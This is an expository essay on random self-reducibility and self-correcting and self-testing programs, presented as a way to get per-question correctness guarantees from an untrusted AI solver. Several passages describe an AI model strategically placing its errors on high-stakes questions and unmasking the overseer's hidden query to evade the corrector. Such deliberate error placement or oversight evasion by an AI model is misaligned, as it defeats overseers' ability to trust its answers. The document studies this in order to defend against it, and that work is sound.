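# Random self-reducibility and self-correcting programs as a model for honesty on each question

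## The gap between being right on most questions and being right on this one

A mathematical function is random self-reducible if its value at any chosen point can be worked out from its values at randomly chosen points. Since the 1980s computer scientists have used this property to build self-correcting programs. These take a program that is right on most inputs, with no indication of which ones, and use it to find the right answer on any single input with high probability. More computation brings that probability as close to certainty as the user wants. The idea belongs to cryptography and to complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. AI safety researchers have since met a similar problem, which is how to rely on one particular answer from a system when all the evidence concerns how often it is right.

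The solver is the untrusted program or AI model. Its error rate, ε, is the fraction of questions from a stated distribution that it answers wrongly. Training and testing can bound ε, which gives an average-case guarantee. This limits the chance of error on a question drawn at random from that distribution, but not on any particular question. A worst-case guarantee bounds the chance of error on every question, including one that an adversary has picked.

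The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described the gap between being right on most questions and being right on a particular one in its May 2025 research agenda. The team chose honesty as its first target because a deceptive system can hide the very information safety depends on, and because people could ask an honest system whether a proposed course of action would do harm. It hoped to prove that a training process with enough data, time and network capacity will produce a system with the desired property. Even with such proofs, the team wrote, learning theory would usually give a success rate of 1-ε. Standard theory treats the remaining failures as randomly scattered over the data, but in the worst case for safety, the model "could strategically control the failures".

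Suppose ε is 0.1% and the system answers a million questions, so it gets 1,000 wrong. Suppose also that a wrong answer would have serious consequences for 1,000 of the million, such as whether a piece of code contains a back door. If the errors are unrelated to the stakes, about one serious question gets a wrong answer. If the model selects which questions to answer wrongly, it can get all 1,000 serious ones wrong. The error rate is 0.1% in both cases, so an examiner who marks a random sample of 1,000 answers should expect to find one mistake either way.

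More training does not close this gap by itself. Developers can keep training a system on the questions it meets in use, but UK AISI's *Learning Theory* notes that this bounds only the average shortfall, so single errors can still occur. It also lists as an open problem whether anyone can restrict what a system is able to do in the remaining ε of cases. It suggests averaging over a large number of outputs, so that nothing depends on a single response. But if the solver is reliably wrong on a question, averaging over repeats of that question gives the same wrong answer.

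### Hiding the chosen question

The remedy from the 1980s is to average over different questions. The overseer generates random questions whose answers together determine the answer to the question that matters, and sends the solver only those. Each random question, taken by itself, is equally likely to be any question, so the solver has probability ε of getting it wrong, wherever its mistakes lie. A solver therefore gains nothing by saving its errors for the important questions.

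In the formal definition, as Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2026) give it in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, f is a function from a set X of questions to a set Y of answers, and R is a set from which the overseer can draw a random element r. A random self-reduction for f consists of query functions q₁, …, qₖ and a recovery rule p. Each query function turns the chosen question x and the random r into a new question, uᵢ = qᵢ(x, r). Two conditions must hold:

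- for every x and every i, if r is uniformly random in R, then uᵢ is uniformly random in X;
- for every x and every r, f(x) = p(x, r, f(u₁), …, f(uₖ)).

The first condition applies to each query on its own. The queries may be correlated with each other, and usually are. If one query is x + r and another is r, each is random by itself, but anyone who sees both can subtract r from x + r to get x.

Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, use a looser version. Each query can have any distribution that depends only on the length of x, and the recovery rule can fail for up to a quarter of the choices of r. They also require the query functions and the recovery rule to run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Without some limit on running time, the recovery rule could compute f(x)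 from scratch without using the solver, and every function would qualify.

### An example from cryptography

The earliest use of the idea that later authors cite is in Goldwasser and Micali's *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984). They wanted an encryption scheme whose messages would reveal nothing to an eavesdropper, and they based it on a question about remainders. The scheme uses a large number n that is the product of two secret primes. A number x is a quadratic residue modulo n if some perfect square leaves the same remainder as x when divided by n. Anyone who knows the primes can easily decide whether x is a residue, but Goldwasser and Micali knew of no efficient method without them. A quick calculation called the Jacobi symbol rules out half of the numbers that share no factor with n, and exactly half of the remaining candidates are residues.

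Suppose a solver answers this question correctly for most candidates, and the overseer cares about one particular x. The overseer picks a random number s that shares no factor with n and multiplies x by s squared. The product is a residue exactly when x is, and is otherwise random. To make the query uniform over all the candidates, the overseer needs a candidate y known to be a non-residue (the encryption scheme publishes one as part of its key). The overseer tosses a coin and, on heads, also multiplies by y, which turns residues into non-residues and vice versa, and then reverses the solver's answer. This is a random self-reduction with a single query. Goldwasser and Micali's proof doesn't use the coin. In their version, the overseer first measures how often the solver answers "residue" on squares the overseer has made, then compares that rate with the rate on the randomized versions of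 x.

For example, when n = 21, the candidates are 1, 4 and 16, which are residues, and 5, 17 and 20, which are not. Suppose the overseer wants to know about 5, and the solver is right about every candidate except 5. Asking about 5 directly gives the wrong answer every time. The reduction turns 5 into each of the six candidates with equal probability, so each try has a five in six chance of being right. If the overseer makes 11 independent tries and takes the majority answer, the chance of a wrong verdict is below half a percent.

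Goldwasser and Micali described their theorem as a way to take an oracle that answers most questions correctly, "but you do not know which ones", and make it answer every question correctly with arbitrarily high probability. It works even if the oracle does only slightly better than a coin toss. They wanted the theorem to show that if the problem is hard for some x, it is hard for nearly all x, since a solver for the typical case would give a solver for every case. Cryptographers need this because a cipher that is hard to break only on rare messages is worthless. The same theorem can also be used to correct a solver that is sometimes wrong.

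### From a low error rate to a guarantee on every question

Most random self-reductions need several queries, and the recovery rule may fail if even one answer is wrong. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. So if each of k queries has probability ε of hitting a mistake, the probability that any of them does is at most kε. The definition can allow correlated queries because this bound holds however the events depend on one another.

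The overseer then reduces the chance of error by majority vote, repeating the whole round with fresh randomness and taking the most common result. Suppose a reduction uses ten queries and the solver's error rate is 0.1%, as in the earlier example. One round then fails at most 1% of the time, and the majority of five rounds is wrong less than once in 100,000. This bound holds for every question, including each of the 1,000 serious ones, but requires fifty queries per question instead of one.

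Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, gives figures for multiplication modulo a number. The solver may be wrong on up to one input in sixteen. Each round makes four queries, so all four answers are right at least three quarters of the time, and 12 ln(1/β) rounds bring the chance of a wrong final answer down to β. For a β of one in a million, that is 166 rounds. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, so extra certainty takes few extra rounds once a single round is right comfortably more than half the time.

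A procedure of this kind is a self-corrector. In the definition Warmbrand takes from the original work, it must return f(x) with probability at least 1-β for every x, provided the solver's error rate is at most ε. This probability comes from the overseer's own random choices, whereas the probability in the average-case guarantee came from the choice of question, which an adversary might control.

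The self-corrector needs only black-box access to the solver. *Black Boxes, Incorporated* (Mahmoody and Wigderson, 2012) describes a black box as something that a computation can send a query x and get back f(x), without knowing how the box works inside. One corrector therefore works for every program for the same function, including faster ones not yet written, and for an AI model it would remove the need to interpret the network. But the calculation also relies on the fixed-solver assumption, which is that the solver's answer to each question is settled before the overseer draws r and does not depend on what else the overseer asks. This assumption is natural for a conventional program, but a model that sees x + r and r in the same conversation could subtract r to recover x.

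### Arithmetic that wraps around

Adding a random number r to a number x can hide x completely in arithmetic modulo a prime p, but not in ordinary integer arithmetic. No random draw makes all integers equally likely, and drawing r from a limited range leaks information about x. If x is a million and r is between 0 and 99, the sum reveals x to within 99. Arithmetic modulo p uses only the numbers 0 to p-1 and keeps the remainder after division by p, so modulo 7, 5 + 4 = 2 and 5 × 3 = 1. Because p is prime, every number except 0 can be multiplied by another to give 1, which makes division possible. A finite set of numbers with all four operations is called a finite field. If r is uniformly random in the field, so is x + r, because for any target u exactly one value of r, namely u - x, makes the sum equal u. The simplest correctors, which are for linear functions, need little more than this uniformity.

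The method also works for polynomials. The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any one term, counting repeats, so x²y + z has degree 3. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general d + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree d in one variable. This holds over finite fields as well as ordinary numbers. Therefore, every polynomial of degree d, in any number of variables, has a random self-reduction with d + 1 queries if the field has at least d + 2 elements.

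Richard Lipton stated that last result in terms of polynomials in a 1989 Princeton technical report, published in 1991, and pointed out that it covers the permanent, a relative of the determinant that is very hard to compute. According to Feigenbaum and Fortnow, Donald Beaver and Joan Feigenbaum had already used the same construction but described it in different terms. They wanted to let a weak private computer use powerful shared ones without revealing its data. Sources differ on who first defined the property. Erata and colleagues credit Goldwasser and Micali, while Feigenbaum and Fortnow write that cryptographers had long used it and that Martín Abadi, Feigenbaum and Joe Kilian were the first to define it formally.

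Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld turned the property into a general method for dealing with faulty programs, in a 1990 conference paper and a 1993 journal version. They paired the self-corrector with a self-tester, which estimates the solver's error rate without a trusted source of answers. Warmbrand relates their reasons for this approach, which would be familiar to anyone who evaluates AI models. A proof that a program is correct is nearly always far more complex than the program, and it doesn't protect against faulty hardware. Checking one program against another fails if both contain the same mistake.

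### Correct answers and honest ones

An answer is correct if it equals f(x) and honest if it reports what the solver believes. It can easily be one without the other, and UK AISI's agenda gives the example of an AI researcher that is honest but wrong. UK AISI also concedes there that its main candidate for training honest systems, a game called debate in which models argue before a judge, currently aims at correctness.

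UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* treats honesty as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. For a single answer this is not quite right, since someone who is mistaken about a fact and lies about it may tell the truth by accident. It is more plausible for a system that is correct nearly all the time over a wide range of questions. Honesty is an attractive goal because many questions have no perfect answer that debate could reach. The present theorems guarantee nothing for those questions, whereas a theorem about honesty might at least ensure that the model gives its best guess. Defining honesty formally is still an open problem. The Institute's first attempt requires, roughly, that no small circuit, meaning no calculation that takes little compute, be much better than chance at distinguishing the model's correct runs from its incorrect ones. The reasoning seems to be that if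 a small circuit could pick out the wrong answers, the model could have detected them too.

The classical results on self-correction concern the true function f and the correctness of the solver's answers, not the solver's beliefs. This is partly an advantage for an overseer, because lies and honest mistakes both count as wrong answers, and the corrector repairs both as long as together they stay within ε. It does not help with a solver that is sincerely mistaken about most questions. Replacing f(x) with the solver's own best guess, g(x), is not enough to produce a theorem about honesty. The recovery rule works because f satisfies an exact identity that ties its value at x to its values elsewhere. A model's beliefs need not satisfy that identity even where the truth does, and then the corrector may return something the model does not believe about x, even if the model answers the random questions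 honestly.

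## Correcting a solver for a linear function

The simplest complete self-corrector handles linear functions. Here, a function f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all inputs x and y. The inputs must form a finite group, which here means a finite set whose elements the overseer can add and subtract without leaving the set. Multiplying by a fixed number a modulo m is linear, because a(x + y) = ax + ay. Another linear function computes whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s in certain fixed positions, where strings are added bit by bit modulo 2.

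To find f(x), the overseer takes these steps:

1. Draw r uniformly at random from the group.
2. Ask the solver about x + r and about r.
3. Subtract the second answer from the first, which gives one vote.
4. Repeat with a fresh r each time, and return the most common vote.

Young (2004) uses this subtraction form in *SelfTestingCorrecting*. The MIT lecture notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* instead use the sum of the answers at r and x - r. The same proof covers both versions.

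### Why one vote is usually right

The query r is uniform because the overseer drew it that way. The query x + r is uniform as well, because the earlier argument about adding a random number modulo a prime holds in any finite group. So the solver has probability ε of being wrong at x + r, and probability ε of being wrong at r. By the union bound, the chance that it is wrong on at least one of them is at most 2ε. In every other case, the vote is

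f(x + r) - f(r) = f(x) + f(r) - f(r) = f(x).

The true failure rate can be lower than 2ε. If the solver tends to be wrong on both queries in the same round, its mistakes affect fewer rounds. Two equal errors in the same round also cancel in the subtraction.

For example, suppose f(x) = 3x modulo 11, and the solver has the wrong answer at 4 and at 9:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
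|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x modulo 11 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Solver's answer | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | **5** | 4 | 7 | 10 | 2 | **0** | 8 |

The overseer wants f(4), which is 1. If it draws r = 6, it asks about 10 and 6, gets 8 and 7, and subtracts to get a vote of 1. Seven of the eleven possible values of r give the right vote. The other four, 0, 4, 5 and 9, give votes of 5, 8, 7 and 6, because one of the two queried entries is wrong. The error rate ε is 2/11 and the chance of a wrong vote is 4/11, which is exactly the 2ε limit.

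Asking the solver about 4 directly gives 5 every time. If its answers vary from one run to the next, repeating the question shows which answer it gives most often at 4, but that answer can still be wrong. Random shifts help because they spread the queries over the whole table. Each wrong entry affects at most two of the eleven values of r, whichever question the overseer started from, so an error at 4 affects the correction of f(4) no more than an error at 9 does.

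### How many votes the overseer needs

Each round uses a fresh r, so the votes are independent, provided the solver does not change its answers in response to earlier queries. If each vote is right with probability at least q > ½, then by Hoeffding's bound the chance that no more than half of t votes are right is at most exp(-2t(q - ½)²). For the linear corrector, q is 1 - 2ε.

If a solver has an error rate of 15%, each vote is right at least 70% of the time, and the bound becomes exp(-0.08t). This is about 1.7% after 51 votes and about 0.03% after 101. Hoeffding's bound overestimates the chance of a wrong majority. If each vote is right exactly 70% of the time, that chance is about 0.14% after 51 votes.

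The number of votes that the bound calls for depends heavily on the solver's error rate:

| Error rate ε | Each vote is right at least | Votes for a 1% chance of error | Votes for a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 10 | 30 |
| 5% | 90% | 15 | 44 |
| 15% | 70% | 58 | 173 |
| 20% | 60% | 231 | 691 |
| 24% | 52% | 5,757 | 17,270 |

Each vote takes two queries. The size of the group does not affect these numbers. The overseer would need at least a thousand correct answers to determine a linear function on all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of a thousand bits, but 116 queries are enough to correct its value at one string with a 1% chance of failure, using a solver that is wrong 15% of the time. *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* draws the same contrast between correcting a function and learning it.

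The argument stops working at an error rate of 25%, because 2ε reaches one half and the right votes may no longer be in the majority. The corrector can still succeed at higher error rates if the wrong votes disagree with each other. With a third wrong entry in the modulo 11 table, ε would be 27%, and as few as five of the eleven values of r might give the right vote. But each error enters one vote with a plus sign and another with a minus sign, so at most three of the six wrong votes could agree, and the right answer would still be the most common. When f has only two possible values, such as odd and even, all the wrong votes agree because there is only one wrong answer. A guarantee for linear functions in general therefore can't rely on the wrong votes disagreeing.

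### Extending the method to other arithmetic

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld apply this method to many basic operations of arithmetic and linear algebra in their journal paper, *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*. They require a corrector to be both "different" and "efficient". As Warmbrand explains these conditions, a corrector is different if it runs faster than any correct program for f, not counting the solver's time. It is efficient if its total running time, including the solver's, is at most a constant multiple of the time the solver takes to answer once.

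The first condition rules out a corrector that computes f itself. The overseer would have no more reason to trust such a corrector than to trust the solver. The linear corrector satisfies this condition for multiplication by a constant, since each vote takes one addition and one subtraction, which are much faster than multiplying large numbers. The second condition is loose because its constant can be large. For example, the corrector for modular multiplication described earlier makes 664 calls to the solver for one product to reduce the chance of error to one in a million.

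If each round makes c queries, the general corrector in Warmbrand's guide allows an error rate of up to 1/(4c), or 1/8 for two queries and 1/16 for four. All the answers in a round are then right at least three quarters of the time. A majority vote would work for any error rate below 1/(2c), but under the stricter limit, 12 ln(1/β) rounds are enough for every solver. Hoeffding's bound reduces this to 8 ln(1/β). To rely on these limits, the overseer must already know that the error rate is low, which the self-tester checks.

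The remainder of x after division by R is linear if the overseer adds remainders modulo R. To hide x, the overseer works with the numbers from 0 to R·2ⁿ - 1, wrapping around at R·2ⁿ. Suppose R is 7, the range has 112 numbers, and x is 40. The overseer might draw 60, which makes the other query 92, since 60 + 92 = 152 and 152 - 112 = 40. The remainders of 60 and 92 are 4 and 1, which add up to 5, the remainder of 40. Wrapping around doesn't change the remainder because 112 is a multiple of 7. The corrector doesn't need a remainder operation of its own to wrap around. The sum of two numbers in the range is always less than twice the size of the range, so one comparison and at most one subtraction are enough.

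The allowed error rate is 1/8. Warmbrand squares 7/8 to get a 49/64 chance, or about 77%, that both answers are right. That would be correct if the queries were independent, but they add up to x, so we can rely only on the union bound, which guarantees at least 75%.

Integer division works the same way if the solver also returns the quotient. The quotients of 60 and 92 are 8 and 13. The overseer adds them to get 21, then subtracts 16, the quotient of 112, to get 5, which is the quotient of 40. If the two remainders add up to 7 or more, it adds 1. For both remainders and quotients, every query uses the same R. The guarantee therefore covers only values of R for which the solver's error rate over x is low. If the solver is wrong on every x for a particular R, it cannot be corrected for that R.

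**Multiplication.** To compute xy modulo R, the overseer randomly splits both numbers, x into x₁ + x₂ and y into y₁ + y₂, and adds the solver's answers for the four products x₁y₁, x₁y₂, x₂y₁ and x₂y₂. Each pair is uniformly random. Splitting only x would take two queries, because the product is linear in x when y is fixed. But both queries would contain the real y, and a solver with a low error rate over random pairs could still be wrong for every x when paired with that y. Because the overseer relies on four answers instead of two, the allowed error rate falls to 1/16.

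For ordinary multiplication of whole numbers, the overseer also has to correct for wraparound. Suppose it wants 37 × 52 and works with the numbers from 0 to 99. It might split 37 into 80 and 57, which add up to 137, and 52 into 20 and 32. The four products are 1,600, 2,560, 1,140 and 1,824, which total 7,124. The first split added 100 to 37, so the overseer subtracts 100 × 52 and gets 1,924, the correct product. In binary, the size of the range is a power of two, so the overseer can find the amount to subtract by adding zeros to the end of a number.

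**Modular exponentiation.** Raising a fixed number a to the power x turns addition into multiplication, since aˣ⁺ʸ = aˣaʸ, so the corrector multiplies its two answers instead of adding them. Modulo a prime p that does not divide a, powers repeat every p - 1 steps, so the overseer draws random exponents between 0 and p - 2. To find 3⁵ modulo 7, it might ask for 3⁴ and 3¹. The answers 4 and 3 multiply to 12, which is 5 modulo 7. Each vote takes one multiplication, while computing the power directly takes more multiplications the more digits x has. If the modulus is not prime, the overseer needs to know how many steps the powers take to repeat. This number is easy to work out from the prime factors of the modulus but hard to find without them.

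To multiply two matrices A and B over a finite field, the overseer draws random matrices R and S and splits A into R and A - R, and B into S and B - S. The solver computes the four products of these parts, and the overseer adds them to get one vote. If the solver is right on 99% of random pairs, each vote is right at least 96% of the time for every A and B. The overseer only adds and subtracts matrices, which takes about n² steps for n by n matrices, fewer than any known method of multiplying them.

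This assumes that when the solver is right, it is right about the whole matrix. Gola, Shinkar and Singh (2024), in *Matrix Multiplication Reductions*, require only that the solver get all but a fraction α of the entries right on average. Such a solver could always make its mistakes in the same place. Their corrector also shifts the rows of the first matrix and the columns of the second by random amounts, which moves each entry of the product to a random position, and it shifts the result back before voting. Each vote on each entry is then right with probability at least 1 - 4α, so the method works for any α below 1/8. The number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of n, because all n² entries must be right.

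This kind of splitting can fail completely with a solver that is right half the time. Asadi, Golovnev and colleagues (2022), in *Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions via Additive Combinatorics*, describe such a solver for multiplication modulo 2. It multiplies correctly when the first entry of A is 0 and returns a matrix of zeros when that entry is 1. If the entry is 1, every way of splitting A leaves at least one piece with a 1 there, and the solver fails on that piece. The overseer can avoid this by doing a little of the multiplication itself. It could change the first entry of A to 0, correct that product, and add the missing part, which is the first row of B. Asadi and colleagues develop a general version of this idea, which changes A and B by simple matrices that are quick to multiply and checks the solver's products with a fast test. Couteau, Melissaris and Radhika Sajith (2026), in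 *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography*, have since reduced the work required to a multiple of 1/α for a solver that is right on any fraction α of inputs.

**Determinants.** To find the determinant of A, the overseer can choose a random matrix R, ask for the determinants of AR and R, and divide the first by the second. This works because the determinant of a product is the product of the determinants. If A is invertible, AR is as random as R. Over a large field hardly any random matrix has a determinant of zero, so the overseer can discard the rounds in which it would have to divide by zero. Two queries again tolerate an error rate of about 1/8 in the solver. Computing AR takes a matrix multiplication, which is too much work for the corrector under the first of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's conditions. The corrector can instead use a second solver for matrix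 multiplication and correct that solver's answers as well.

The method does not work if A has determinant zero, because then AR always has determinant zero too. Such matrices are so rare over a large field that a solver could be wrong about all of them and still have a very low error rate. But the determinant is a polynomial of degree n in the entries of the matrix, so the overseer can use the method for polynomials instead. That method covers every matrix but takes n + 1 queries per round.

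## Testing that a solver is right on most questions

Every guarantee for a corrector assumes that the solver's error rate is low. An overseer could measure that rate by checking a random sample against a trusted source of answers, but an overseer with such a source has less need of the solver. The self-tester that Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld paired with their corrector relies mainly on the solver's own answers. In Warmbrand's definition, the tester must, with probability at least 1-β, pass a solver whose error rate is at most ε₁ and fail one whose error rate is at least ε₂. Either verdict is acceptable between these thresholds, because no finite sample can reliably separate two almost equal error rates. If the overseer wants to use the corrector afterwards, ε₂ must be no higher than the error rate the corrector tolerates.

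### The linearity test

Let P(x) be the solver's answer to x. In each round of the test for linear functions, the overseer draws x and y independently and uniformly from the group, asks the solver about x, y and x + y, and checks whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). The failure rate, δ, is the fraction of all pairs (x, y) for which this check fails. Like the corrector, the test relies on the fixed-solver assumption. It also requires exact equality, so it does not suit solvers that round their answers.

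A solver that computes a linear function never fails the test. If the solver differs from a linear function on a fraction τ of inputs, it fails at most 3τ of the time, since each of the three queries is uniformly random. The overseer needs the converse, that a low failure rate means few errors, which is harder to prove. Ben Or, Coppersmith and colleagues (2004) prove it in *Non-Abelian Homomorphism Testing, and Distributions Close to Their Self-Convolutions*. If the failure rate δ is below 2/9, the solver matches some linear function on all but a fraction τ of inputs, where τ is at most the smaller root of 3τ - 6τ² = δ. For small δ, this root is about δ/3. Even when δ is just under 2/9, τ is at most about 9%, well below the 25% at which the linear corrector stops working.

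A solver with a failure rate of 1% or more has less than a 1% chance of passing 459 rounds in a row. An overseer who sees 459 passes can therefore conclude, with 99% confidence, that the solver differs from some linear function on at most 0.34% of inputs. The number of rounds is the same whether the group has a thousand elements or 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

### Why a low failure rate means few errors

The proof builds the linear function g from the solver's answers. For each input a, g(a) is the most common value of P(a + x) - P(x) over all x in the group. The linear corrector samples these same values, so with enough samples it would return g(a).

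The first step is to show that, for every a, one value wins a clear majority of the votes. The votes from random x and y agree if P(a + x) - P(a + y) = P(x) - P(y). Both sides equal P(x - y) unless a linearity check fails, either on the pair a + y and x - y or on the pair y and x - y. Each pair is uniformly random, so each check fails with probability δ. The two votes therefore agree with probability at least 1 - 2δ, which is more than 5/9 when δ is below 2/9. Agreement above 5/9 is possible only if a single value has more than two thirds of the votes.

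Next, g is linear. Fix any a and b, and draw a random y. Each of these equations says that one particular voter votes for the winner:

- g(a) = P(a + y) - P(y)
- g(b) = P(y) - P(y - b)
- g(a + b) = P(a + y) - P(y - b)

Each equation fails with probability less than one third, so at least one fails with probability less than 1, and some y must satisfy all three. Adding the first two for that y gives g(a) + g(b) = g(a + b). This equation does not contain y, so it holds with certainty for every a and b.

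It remains to show that g is close to P. If P(a) differs from g(a), more than two thirds of the choices of x vote for g(a), and the linearity check on a and x fails for each of them. So δ is at least two thirds of τ. Because g is linear, the check must also fail whenever P differs from g at exactly one of the three points. This happens with probability at least 3τ - 6τ², which is the sharper bound that Ben-Or and colleagues get.

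### Coppersmith's example

The lecture notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* give a simpler proof that needs δ to be below 1/16. Better proofs raised the limit to 2/9, but no proof can raise it further for groups in general, because Don Coppersmith found a function that fails exactly 2/9 of the time and is far from linear. Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, describe it. The solver works modulo a multiple of 3 and rounds each number to the nearest multiple of 3. Modulo 9, its answers are:

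| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(x) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

If x or y is a multiple of 3, the check passes. It also passes if one is just above a multiple of 3 and the other just below, because the rounding errors cancel. It fails only if both are just above, as when P(1) + P(1) is 0 but P(2) is 3, or both just below. Each of these two failing cases has probability 1/9, so the solver passes 7/9 of the time. Yet no linear function matches it on more than three of the nine inputs. For example, f(x) = x matches it only at 0, 3 and 6.

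The example also shows where the proof breaks down. For every a, P(a) gets at least two thirds of the vote, so g(a) equals P(a) and the corrector would return the same rounded answers. For a = b = 1, each of the three equations fails for exactly one third of the values of y, and no y satisfies all three. When the test's failure rate is below 2/9, at least one y always satisfies all three.

A failure rate of 2/9 or more gives little information by itself about the error rate. Bellare and colleagues point out that a solver can be further from every linear function and fail less often. At a distance of 1/4 it must fail at least 3/8 of the time, while Coppersmith's solver, at a distance of 2/3, fails 2/9 of the time. Ben Or and colleagues give a version, from the integers modulo 3ᵏ to those modulo 3ᵏ⁻¹, that matches each linear function on only three inputs, so for large k it is wrong almost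 everywhere. Mittal and Roy (2025), in *A General Framework for Low Soundness Homomorphism Testing*, have since designed tests that give information at lower pass rates on such groups. These tests choose queries with unequal probabilities that depend on the group, and check whether any linear function fits all the answers.

This difficulty does not arise when the inputs are strings of bits and each answer is a single bit. Bellare and colleagues proved that δ is then always at least τ, the distance from the nearest linear function. They also proved that a solver at a distance of 1/4 or more fails the test at least 45/128 of the time, or about 35%. A failure rate below 45/128 therefore guarantees that the corrector will work.

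Raskhodnikova (2020), in *Sublinear Algorithms*, gives a short proof that δ is at least τ. The proof represents the two possible answers as 1 and -1, and gives each linear function a weight of 1 minus twice the fraction of inputs on which P differs from it. The squares of these weights add up to 1, so the sum of their cubes is at most the largest weight. That weight belongs to the nearest linear function and equals 1 - 2τ. The solver's pass rate is one half plus half the sum of the cubes, so it is at most 1 - τ.

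### Testing polynomials along a line

Ronitt Rubinfeld and Madhu Sudan extended the method to polynomials in *Robust Characterizations of Polynomials with Applications to Program Testing* (1996). Goldreich describes their test in *Lecture Notes on Low Degree Tests* (2016), for polynomials of degree at most d over a field of prime size greater than 2d. The overseer picks a random point x and a random direction h, and asks the solver for the polynomial's values at the d + 2 points x, x + h, x + 2h, ..., x + (d + 1)h. On a line, a polynomial of degree at most d in many variables becomes a polynomial of degree at most d in one variable, so its values at d + 1 of these points determine its value at the remaining one. The overseer checks that the solver's answers are consistent with this.

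For degree 2, the check is P(x) = 3P(x + h) - 3P(x + 2h) + P(x + 3h). Suppose the solver squares numbers modulo 11 and the overseer draws x = 1 and h = 2. The four queries are 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the answers are 1, 9, 3 and 5. The right-hand side is 27 - 9 + 5 = 23, which is 1 modulo 11 and so matches the answer for x = 1.

If a solver fails the test with probability δ, and δ is below 1/(2(d + 2)²), then the solver differs from some polynomial of degree d on at most a 2δ fraction of inputs. The proof again defines g by a vote, taking g(x) to be the value most often implied by the solver's answers at the other d + 1 points on random lines through x.

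This guarantee requires more tests as the degree d rises. Goldreich describes a variant by Friedl and Sudan that replaces the last point with a random point on the line. A solver fails this test with probability at least τ/2 or about 1/8, whichever is smaller, regardless of d, provided the field is large enough compared with d. For a polynomial of degree 100, a corrector that makes 101 queries per vote needs the solver's error rate to be below 1/202. To establish that with 99% confidence, the overseer needs about 96,000 passes in a row under the original guarantee and about 1,900 under Friedl and Sudan's.

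Some identities make poor tests. Suppose the overseer works modulo a large prime and checks only that P(x + 1) = P(x) + 3. A solver that returns 3x on the lower half of the range and 3x + 1 on the upper half violates this at only two points, where the halves meet and where the range wraps around. A random sample will almost certainly miss both, although the solver is wrong on half its inputs. The linearity test catches the same solver in about five rounds out of eight, because it compares points from all over the range. Sudan (2011), in *Testing Linear Properties*, explains that a test with a fixed number of queries needs redundancy, meaning that a constant fraction of its checks must follow from the others.

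### Consistent but wrong

The linearity test shows that P is close to some linear function, which may not be the intended one. Suppose the overseer wants 3x modulo 11 and the solver returns 4x for every x. The solver passes every round, because 4x + 4y = 4(x + y). The corrector then returns 4x as well, by a unanimous vote. The solver is right only at 0, so its error rate is 10/11. More rounds will not reveal this, because the test never uses the number 3 and so cannot distinguish 3x from 4x.

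Devadas and Rubinfeld (2014), in *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers with an Elementary Proof*, distinguish a property tester, which accepts every function in a family, from a self-tester, which accepts only the intended one. Their self-tester for multiplying n-bit numbers by a fixed b uses one product that the overseer can find without the solver, b·2ⁿ, which in binary is b followed by n zeros. For random values of x, the overseer checks that the solver's answers satisfy P(x) + P(2ⁿ - x) = b·2ⁿ, then runs a version of the linearity test that allows for wraparound. If b is 3, a solver that multiplies by 4 fails the first check every time. An overseer who doesn't know b can only ask the solver for P(2ⁿ) and divide by 2ⁿ. Devadas and Rubinfeld note that this procedure "essentially learns the value of b", but that value comes from the program under test.

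A known value such as b·2ⁿ lets the test distinguish the correct function from other linear functions. For many functions, the overseer can use the values at the group's generators, the elements from which repeated addition produces all the others. The number 1 generates the integers modulo 11, so a linear function that is 3 at 1 must be 3x everywhere. Asking the solver about 1 directly is not enough, because it could return 3 there and 4x everywhere else. Warmbrand describes a neighbor test that avoids this by drawing a random z and checking that P(z + 1) = P(z) + 3. On its own, this check misses a solver with a different error on each half of the range, but it is enough when combined with the linearity test. If P is close to a linear function other than the correct one, nearly every neighbor check fails.

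For multiplication modulo a number, the anchor is 1 × y = y, so the neighbor check tests whether adding 1 to z adds y to the product. For a one-in-a-million chance of error, Warmbrand's tester makes about 17,500 linearity checks but fewer than 500 neighbor checks. A solver can fail up to a quarter of the neighbor checks and still pass, but only 1/144 of the linearity checks. The whole test takes about 53,500 calls to the solver, and the overseer runs it once per solver, not once per question.

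Some groups have many generators. Strings of a thousand bits need a thousand, one for each position, and the overseer may not know the right answer at all of them. Comparing the corrector's output with trusted answers at random points needs fewer trusted answers. Two different linear functions from bit strings to single bits differ on exactly half of all inputs, so a wrong one passes seven such comparisons with probability 1/128. Without the linearity test, the overseer would need 459 trusted answers to show with 99% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. The test greatly reduces that number but cannot reduce it to zero.

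For other functions, the overseer can start with the smallest cases and work up. The determinant of a k by k matrix is a sum of k determinants of size k - 1, each multiplied by an entry from the first row, with alternating signs. The determinant of a 1 by 1 matrix is its only entry, so the overseer can calculate determinants of random 2 by 2 matrices and compare them with the solver's answers. If the solver passes, the overseer corrects its answers for size 2, uses them to test size 3, and continues up to the size it needs. Correction matters at every stage because each comparison at size k uses k smaller determinants, and uncorrected errors could multiply from one size to the next.

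A solver that doubles every determinant passes the polynomial test at each size, and its answers at each size agree with its answers at the size below. The overseer can catch the error only by knowing the determinant of a 1 by 1 matrix.

### Consistent falsehoods

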